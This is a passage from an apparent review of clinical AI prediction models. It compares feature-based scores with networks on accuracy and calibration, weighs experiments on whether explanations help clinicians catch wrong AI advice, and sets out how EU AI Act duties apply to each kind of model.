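*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports similar results for cancer. Two networks using health records predicted it better three years ahead than boosted trees using only diagnoses did one year ahead. Adding drugs, procedures and demographic details improved the trees significantly, so some of the networks' lead came from having more information, but the networks still predicted better than the improved trees.

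### Clinical notes

ClinStructor tests the premise on text. K and colleagues converted admission notes into answers to fifty questions. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. The researchers reconstructed each note from the discharge summary by keeping only the sections with information available at admission.

The researchers ran the experiment in two versions, with Llama 3.3 as the large language model that proposed and answered the questions in one and Qwen 2.5 in the other. In each version they trained several smaller models to predict death from the answers, and trained the same small models on the raw notes for comparison. They used 7,078 notes for training and 2,050 for the final test. The table gives the AUCs for the best and the smallest model in each version:

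| Source of the answers | Model that made the prediction | Fifty answers | Raw notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meditron3, 8 billion parameters | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Llama | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.819 | 0.862 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.856 |

Raw notes gave a higher AUC than features in all eight pairings that K and colleagues tested, by 0.013 to 0.043. The gap was largest for the smallest models. With 2,050 test notes, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.015, so the size of the smaller gaps is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why raw notes did better every time.

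A doctor could read ten answers more easily than fifty. The Llama version, a small model, reached an AUC of 0.849 with ten questions, almost the same as its 0.854 with all fifty. The Qwen version's AUC fell from 0.869 with fifty questions to 0.741 with ten, but was 0.849 with twenty. A short list can evidently work, but developers need to test the particular list.

ClinStructor is a hybrid whose last stage is a fine-tuned language model, so these figures measure the accuracy lost by turning notes into named answers, but not any loss from using a readable formula. K and colleagues did not test a version that ends in a table of weights, but they expect it might be even less accurate.

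Part of the raw notes' advantage may not carry over to other hospitals, though, because a network trained on them can learn the habits of one hospital's staff, or a phrase that reveals whether the patient died. K and colleagues argue that fifty standard questions should work better across hospitals that write notes differently. This is plausible, but they tested ClinStructor only on MIMIC-III and have no results from other hospitals.

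### Speech and images

Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior on medical images and text. One reason is that nobody has a short list of measurements that captures everything useful in an X-ray. But relying on named features need not reduce accuracy much. Koh and colleagues' network graded knee arthritis from ten named features about as accurately as an ordinary network did. A network still had to find those features in the image, so the result is better evidence for readable concepts than for measurements designed by hand.

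Rudin's exception for images may not cover every medical use of them. Detecting a fracture on an X-ray is much like recognising a chair in a photograph, but predictions of whether a patient will need a new knee within five years are noisy, because the outcome depends on weight, work and luck as well as on what the X-ray shows. Once software has measured the joint, a simple formula might predict knee replacement as well as a complex one.

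In speech analysis, small datasets make any gap in accuracy hard to measure. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) lists 17 collections of recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, dementia and other conditions. Twelve include fewer than 100 patients, and six are closed to outside researchers.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested three networks for dementia detection on 48 people, half of them with dementia. The networks had AUCs between 0.876 and 0.891, and the one that classified the most people correctly had the lowest AUC. With so few people, the margin of error on each AUC is about 0.1 either way. The study did not include a model built on hand-picked features, such as the length of pauses. Even if such a model had scored an AUC of 0.82, nobody could have said with confidence that it was worse.

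### Correct risks and new hospitals

AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who relied on those percentages might send dangerously ill people home. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. All three of Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's networks were poorly calibrated, with an average gap of about 17 percentage points between predicted and observed rates. According to Hu and colleagues, 79% of the studies in the 2019 review did not report calibration.

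Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared the models' calibration with that of a form of logistic regression suited to rare outcomes, using simulated patients whose true risks are known exactly. TabPFN-3.5 matched the regression, within a margin fixed beforehand, in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and beat it in the other four, all of which had 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them. Another foundation model, TabICLv2, did worse on rare outcomes in the largest samples, where it predicted an average risk of about 2.4% instead of 3%.

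Logistic regression was not reliably well calibrated either. When Ebrahim fitted it to 3,000 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, only about three quarters of the models met a basic standard of calibration.

Results from real hospitals vary more. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, TabPFN had a Brier score of 0.124 on one dataset, compared with 0.134 for both logistic regression and CatBoost. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

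Moving a model to another hospital can affect its accuracy more than the choice of method does. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long intensive-care stays after heart surgery. The model's AUC was 0.774 on data from the original source and 0.645 at other hospitals. The developers had found no significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression, but chose CatBoost, partly because it handles curved effects without manually added terms and partly because SHAP can explain its predictions. On that evidence, they could have used logistic regression, the more readable model, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

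A model that does better in the original test can also do worse at another site. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, TabPFN beat boosted trees 0.964 to 0.890 in the original test, but the trees did better at an outside site, 0.912 to 0.858. Logistic regression has done reasonably well at outside sites. Liu, Fan and Zou, in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, chose it for stroke patients after it had the highest AUC of six methods, and it discriminated well at the outside hospitals.

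A simple structure may help a model stay accurate when new patients differ from those it was trained on. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region of the data from each of 40 general datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than boosted trees. The experiment covered only unfamiliar combinations of values, not other changes that may occur in a hospital, such as changes in how staff write notes or how often they order a test.

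The outcome may also be more or less common in a new hospital. Suppose 10% of patients died where a model was trained and 5% die where a hospital uses it. If nothing else differs, a predicted risk of 20% should be lowered to about 11%. On four real clinical datasets, Ebrahim found that no method handled such changes well, but that adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients largely corrected them. In a readable model, part of the adjustment is a new number in the baseline row. A network's output can be adjusted in the same way, so the pipeline has little advantage. Adjusting with too few patients can make predictions worse, and in the simulations 100 were too few for models trained on 500.

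ClinStructor would need the same correction before anyone used it on a ward. K and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the patients had died, far above the real rate, and a model trained this way will overestimate most patients' risk.

### What a small gap means in patients

Suppose an intensive care unit admits 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die. It can use ClinStructor's Meditron model on the fifty answers, with an AUC of 0.860, or the same model on raw notes, with an AUC of 0.889. It sets the threshold for either version so that 10% of the survivors, or 90 patients, trigger false alarms. The AUC alone does not determine how many of the patients who die each version would flag, but a common simplification is to assume that the scores of survivors and of patients who die follow two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the raw-note version would flag about 67 of the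 100 patients who die and the structured version about 60, so the structured version would miss about seven more patients per 1,000 admissions. For the best Qwen models, the difference would be about three.

Comparing models by AUC alone can mislead when the AUCs are close. In the study of patients with coronary artery disease, boosted trees had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression, at 0.853 against 0.848. But at the reported thresholds, logistic regression correctly predicted 776 of every 1,000 deaths, while the trees predicted 747. Logistic regression also produced 18 more false alarms per 1,000 survivors. A hospital more concerned about missed deaths than extra checks might reasonably prefer logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

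The seven missed patients may not mean seven avoidable deaths, because doctors will recognise some of them as very ill without software and cannot save others. London's advice not to sacrifice accuracy for readability still makes sense if doctors would follow the score whether or not they saw the reasons, because the hospital would then miss seven patients and gain nothing in return. The table could make up for its lower AUC if doctors use it to catch errors, as the doctor of the 78-year-old man could when she noticed that no row covered his immune-suppressing drugs. In this example, they would have to find at least seven such patients in every 1,000 admissions whom they would otherwise have missed.

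## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

The developers' fifth premise is that doctors make better use of an output when they can see the reasons for it. Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians many times but have measured several different things.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has heart failure, but a program rates pneumonia as the likely cause. Researchers could ask the doctor how much she trusts the program, record whether she switches to its diagnosis, or check whether her final diagnosis is right. They could also choose a case the program gets wrong and see whether she notices.

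These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose the program is right about 90 patients in 100 and the doctor working alone is right about 80. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every output would raise her trust, her agreement with the program and her accuracy, which would reach 90%. But she would catch none of the program's ten errors, and a law that relies on her oversight depends on her catching them.

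Clinicians' reported trust in AI is also a poor guide to what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a "perception-behavior gap", in which clinicians express scepticism about AI advice but rely on it anyway. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, and found that only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

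### When a language model explains itself

The best recent evidence that explanations help clinicians comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and a scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

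Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, so the group shown the reasoning also got more accurate advice. When the researchers kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness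 still favoured the reasoning.

However, the reasoning did not make the radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, those who saw the reasoning accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 25% or 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis and a few accompanying words, depending on whether those words were correct. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses accepted a wrong first choice far more often, between 63% and 80% of the time. Doctors normally work through such lists themselves, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options discourage them from thinking of a sixth. The radiologists rated all the formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show that the list was more likely to mislead them.

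*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of justification, cited sources, in dermatology. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites what it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

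In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support in the sources. Every physician saw the sources, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to the answers alone.

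The physicians had reason to be impressed by a supporting source, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found at least one source supportive, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a clue that is right on average can still mislead in individual cases. The same may be true of the fluent rationales that clinicians preferred in Hou and Wang's survey. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

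Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of their 50 physicians access to a language model that could give explanations as long as they liked. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

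### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

Earlier experiments mostly used images. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative because it deliberately introduced errors. In the study, 457 clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw explanations marked on the chest X-rays. For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

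The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, with a margin of error from nearly three points worse to seven points better. They may have helped modestly, but they did not cancel the harm.

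Other studies of highlighted images have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, including heat maps, from AI that analyses medical images. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's output and 88.5% with a heat map as well, so nearly all of the gain came from the output. Across the review, highlighting tended to improve clinicians' opinion of a system, but its effect on their decisions was less clear.

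Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count combines studies of very different tasks and does not show how large the effects were. Trust rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. Some of the falls were desirable because the explanations made clinicians doubt wrong advice. But in three studies, when the AI was wrong, clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation will lead clinicians to trust a wrong answer.

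Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues had reached a similar result on trust in a 2024 systematic review of ten studies. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. The reviewers warned that more trust is not a benefit in itself, since AI recommendations can be wrong.

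*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which post-hoc explanations made clinicians and AI more accurate together. The paper argues that these explanations can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, just as a colleague's explanation can be useful without reproducing the colleague's reasoning. This is a fair point about average accuracy, but it does not address the finding by Jabbour's team that accuracy fell because the model made systematic errors.

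### Whether readable models do better

A developer of feature pipelines might say that none of this applies to her product, because its table of weights is the calculation itself. A heat map, by contrast, shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, and a language model's rationale may have little to do with its answer.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of that reply, though it was not a medical study. About 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression on either two or eight features. Some saw the features and their weights, and others saw only the model's price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. When the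 model badly mispriced an unusual flat, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers thought the extra numbers had overloaded them and distracted them from what was odd about the flat.

Doctors have training, can examine the patient, and often know things that the record does not contain, so a result from amateurs estimating house prices may not apply to them. The result is still a problem for the fifth premise, because the explanation was perfectly faithful, short and easy to understand, and it did not help people notice errors.

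Hardly anyone seems to have run the equivalent experiment in medicine, giving one group of clinicians a readable score and another group an opaque model for the same patients. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 26 used deep learning, 12 used simulated AI advice, and only two used traditional machine learning. The claim that a table of named features makes doctors safer is therefore mostly inferred from studies of other kinds of explanation.

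Some of those results are encouraging. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explaining a particular patient's result, as a table does, worked better than giving general information about the model. Ud Din and colleagues report that explanations based on concepts or similar examples were associated with better decisions in several studies. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a radiography experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples.

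*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI that audits computer code, summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This would explain much of the medical evidence. A radiologist can check a claim that there is fluid at the base of the left lung by looking there, but to check a red patch the AI marks on an X-ray, she has to read the X-ray again, which is the whole task. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that checkable explanations did support this sort of looking. However, the study always paired the wrong advice with the same few X-rays, so it can't separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a difficult image.

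By this standard, the short table works well for catching a wrong measurement. If it shows that fast breathing raised a patient's estimated risk, his doctor can count his breaths again in a minute, far less time than estimating the risk from scratch would take. The table helps much less when the doctor has to notice something missing from it. No row prompted the doctor of the 78-year-old man to think about the drugs that suppress his immune system. The table also doesn't help her notice a wrong weight.

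Doctors might therefore catch enough errors in the table to make up for the few extra patients a slightly less accurate model misses, but no experiment has yet shown this.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead clinicians to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software did not raise it. Researchers first studied it in aviation and have since measured it in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting categories for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

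Few real systems will be wrong so often right after a perfect start, and other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates from tissue slides, experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

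The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged what was wrong with patients' throats, reviewed a model's output and judged again. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In 102 assessments the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 24 of these (23.5%) the clinician switched to the wrong answer. When clinician and model disagreed, the clinician adopted the model's answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong. That difference could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, so the study does not clearly show that clinicians could tell good advice from bad.

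Measured rates of over-reliance also depend on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants graded images with AI help and over-relied on the AI in 15.6% of trials, judged by the dataset's original labels. The rate fell to 11.4% when the 23 most ambiguous of the 50 images were excluded, and to 7.8% when the remaining images were judged by independent radiologists' readings. In every case of over-reliance that was left, participants had agreed with the AI when it missed disease.

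### Alternatives to explanation

Several groups have tried to reduce automation bias without explaining the AI's advice. One approach is to tell doctors how likely the advice is to be right, as the clinicians interviewed in Toronto had asked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating supplied by language models from three families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

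This gain is one of the clearest in the literature, and the doctors did not need to know how ChatGPT had reached its answer. We can't tell from the trial whether the test score or the traffic light caused the gain. A confidence signal can also mislead doctors. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but made it worse when the AI was highly certain.

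A more drastic approach is to hide predictions that are probably wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who were treating the same condition as in the 2023 study. Some saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the screen replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. The table gives the results for the conditions that the model got wrong:

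| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message in place of the wrong predictions | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the wrong predictions were shown. All of them had confirmed beforehand that the message shown when a prediction was hidden meant neither yes nor no. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken it as a "no" anyway, or that the predictions still on the screen came to mind more easily. A real filter could not work this well, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

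Designers can also make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* and Bjelogrlic and colleagues both cite research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance, though Bjelogrlic's team notes that it makes systems less pleasant to use. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to point the other way, in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible because people accept early advice more readily, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right and does harm when it is wrong. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and physicians did better with either than with conventional resources. Committing first does not eliminate over-reliance. Chanda's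 physicians had all written down their own answers, and they still gave up about a third of the right ones when CORA wrongly disagreed.

Training is the remedy that hospitals can most easily adopt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations for six cases, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group given the errors scored 14 points lower after adjustment. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the erroneous advice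 from lowering the physicians' scores.

Using decision-support software may teach clinicians more than a course does. In the 2025 study by Jabbour's team, clinicians who had used such software before recovered all of their lost accuracy once the wrong predictions stopped, while the others recovered only a quarter. The experienced group were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

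### What follows for a law that relies on oversight

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to stay aware of automation bias and to override the system when they should. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that clinical decision software leaves responsibility with the clinician, while the Act mostly regulates providers and deployers. The Act contains little about what the clinician needs. The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though their training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

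They also suggest that a provider cannot cite an on-screen feature, such as a heat map, a paragraph of reasoning or a table of weights, as proof that oversight works. Better evidence would come from testing the system with the clinicians who will use it, on cases that include some it gets wrong, and counting how many errors they catch with and without the feature. Such a test need not be expensive. In the 2025 study by Jabbour's team, each clinician spent about 20 minutes on an online survey and received a $50 gift card, for a total of roughly $13,000. An online survey lacks the pressure of a ward, but it would expose a design as bad as the list of five diagnoses.

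Any improvement in clinicians' decisions might not last. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, became worse at finding abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. A doctor can overrule a program only if she could have reached a better answer herself, and regular use may gradually weaken that ability.

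## Meeting the Act's duties with each kind of model

Suppose a company has built two versions of a program that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital, and wants to sell one to European hospitals. The first version is a ten-feature score. A general language model reads the admission note and fills in the features that the database lacks, such as confusion, and a logistic regression combines all ten. The second is a language model fine-tuned on 10,000 admission notes. Both would be high-risk as medical devices, so the same articles of the AI Act apply to both. The developers are only partly right to conclude that the score would meet the transparency duties more easily, because several of the most laborious duties take about as much work for either version.

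### Duty by duty

| Duty | Ten-feature score | Fine-tuned language model | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Purpose, test results, known risks, upkeep | The same | Neither |
| Information that explains the output | The rows of the table | None, unless the company adds a post-hoc method | Score |
| Interpretation tools | A risk scale, and rows that a doctor can correct | A risk scale, and perhaps highlighting that needs its own tests | Score |
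| Accuracy and subgroup performance | Tests on new patients, plus tests of the extracted features | Tests on new patients | Fine-tuned model, slightly |
| Data governance | Checks on ten named variables | Checks on 10,000 free-text notes | Score |
| Logs | The extracted values, their contributions and the total | The note and the percentage | Score, slightly |
| Human oversight | Doctors can see some grounds for overriding | Doctors have only general warnings | Score, if doctors use the rows |
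| Technical documentation | Every weight, plus a file on the extractor | Architecture, training and tests | Score, slightly |

The first row covers a lot of work. Besides the items already discussed, Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text requires instructions to state the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, its maintenance and software updates, and any changes the provider planned at the time of the first assessment. None of this depends on whether anyone can read the model. A short formula does help its developer foresee some failures, because she can work out how the total changes if a hospital doesn't measure albumin, whereas the network's developer would have to find out by testing.

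Meeting the accuracy requirement is also much the same task for both versions. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no number, so a slightly lower AUC does not put the score in breach. Reporting performance for particular groups is harder. If the company tests on 2,000 patients, of whom 8% belong to some minority and 10% of those die, it has only 16 deaths in that group. An AUC of 0.86 would then have a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. The company can narrow that margin only by testing on more patients, whichever version it sells.

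The data governance duties in Article 10 are easier to meet with the score. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must look for biases in them. An analyst can plot ten variables in an afternoon and spot something like the missing heart rates in Caruana's pneumonia records. The company can't plot 10,000 notes, so it would have to search them for phrases that reveal the outcome and for the habits of particular hospitals, without a complete list of what to look for.

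Article 12 requires both versions to record events automatically. The score's log is more useful afterwards because it shows that the program classified the patient as confused and how much that added to the score. The company has to store those values when the program produces them, because a language model may give a different answer if someone runs it on the same note a year later.

The advantage in human oversight is the least certain because it depends on doctors using the rows to catch errors, and the experiments so far don't show that they would. Both versions therefore need the same test with clinicians. If a company skipped this test because its model was readable, its file would be weaker than that of a competitor that had run the test.

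The duties that clearly depend on the type of model are those most closely related to explanation. The score's provider can correctly describe the score's capability to explain its output in a paragraph. The network's provider can state that the network has no such capability, which the wording of Article 13 seems to permit, or it can add highlighting, in which case it must measure how faithful the highlighting is to the network and describe its limits honestly.

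### Validating the feature extractor

The output of a score based on notes also includes statements about the patient, which a fine-tuned model's output never does. If a row reads "confused: +1.2", the company needs to know how often that is false. The overall AUC doesn't measure this, because a score can rank patients well even if one of its ten features is wrong for many of them.

To measure this, the company might ask clinicians to check all ten features in 400 notes, or 4,000 values. At a minute each, this would take about 67 hours. A second reader would double the time but be worthwhile, because human annotations can also be wrong, as in the study of social factors in patients' records.

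Suppose the readers find that the extractor recorded confusion incorrectly in 12 of the 400 notes, or 3%. If only 40 of the patients were confused and all 12 errors were among them, the extractor missed 30% of the confused patients. The company should therefore report missed findings and false findings separately. It also has to look at subgroups again. If 32 of the notes concern patients who spoke through an interpreter, and the extractor made one error among them, the true error rate for these patients could be from under 1% to about 16%.

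The Act doesn't mention feature extractors, but it would be risky for a company whose selling point is the table to argue that Article 15 concerns only the final percentage. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and a doctor who reads a false row in the table will misinterpret the output.

Changing the prompt or the version of the language model means testing again, though the second round costs less because the company can reuse the clinicians' answers. The company can avoid most of this work by taking all its features from database fields such as age, blood pressure and blood results, though somebody still has to check that the fields mean what they appear to mean. The score would then lose any feature that staff record only in notes, probably including confusion.

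### Getting information from the supplier

Most companies that make clinical scores will pay for access to someone else's general language model or download one, rather than build their own. The supplier then holds information that the provider may need for its documentation. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes these as general responsibilities for any third party whose tools, services or components go into a high-risk system. It also notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page now lists AI models among the things supplied.

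For the ten-feature score, a useful agreement would fix the version of the language model, require notice before the supplier withdraws it, list known failures and settle whether the supplier keeps patients' notes. Article 25(4) doesn't specify these terms, and it provides no fallback if the supplier refuses. A start-up that buys a large company's service on standard terms has little power to negotiate, yet it remains responsible for the product. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, may publish model contract terms, but they would be voluntary. Even with such an agreement, the provider has to measure for itself how often the language model misses confusion in Finnish admission notes, because no supplier can state that rate.

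The fine-tuned model also carries this burden, because it starts from somebody else's pretrained network and the company may know little about the text on which the supplier trained it. But a company that has downloaded and fine-tuned a network has more control, because it holds the weights and the model stays the same until the company changes it. A pipeline that sends notes to an online service depends on the supplier to keep the old version running.

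Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence from needing a written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. Under the rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The supplier of a small text classifier on an open licence would therefore be exempt, while the supplier of a large downloadable language model would need a written agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on it. People who download such a model normally accept a licence without ever speaking to the supplier, and it is unclear whether a licence can serve as the agreement.

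A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool is in a worse position. Under Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider must give the hospital, as the new provider, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies can say this in their terms of use, which would leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties without a right to the information.

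A score that uses only database fields avoids these questions, so the simplest version of the feature pipeline, which has no language model, has the strongest claim to easy compliance.

### How developers claim compliance

Developers who cite the Act in their papers have mostly built something more complicated. Hummel and colleagues give the most careful account, of a system that helps intensive care coordinators decide which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. Two of them work for the company developing it, and two others advised their government during the negotiations on the Act. A deep neural network, trained on records from 2017 to 2024, predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, and the risks of death and readmission. A heat map based on SHAP displays the five most important features hour by hour, in red where they lengthened the predicted stay and green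 where they shortened it.

The team argues that this heat map helps with three articles of the Act. The first is Article 9, on risk management. The team says doctors may rely on the predictions uncritically, and that explanations with the "potential" to make them think harder are one way to reduce that risk. This argument fits the wording of Article 9, which requires targeted measures against known risks. However, the team bases its choice on a workshop, interviews and a round with a clinician, which show what clinicians want but not whether seeing the heat map helps them catch more errors. The 2023 experiment by Jabbour's team gives little reason to expect a large effect.

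The second claim, that the heat map helps the hospital to interpret outputs as Article 13 requires, is sound if the heat map is faithful. The team plans to test methods for faithfulness when it selects one. The third claim goes too far. Hummel and colleagues call a suitable explanation method "crucial" for human oversight, but Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. Elsewhere they are more cautious, accepting that an explanation doesn't show whether a prediction is right and warning against using explanations to make unsuitable systems look acceptable.

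The plan to keep retraining the network causes another difficulty, because some updates may change its architecture. The team chose explanation methods that work with any neural network, so the software would still work after such a change. But the instructions for use must describe changes that the provider planned at the first assessment, and an unplanned change of architecture could well count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The team would also have to test the heat maps again after a change of architecture.

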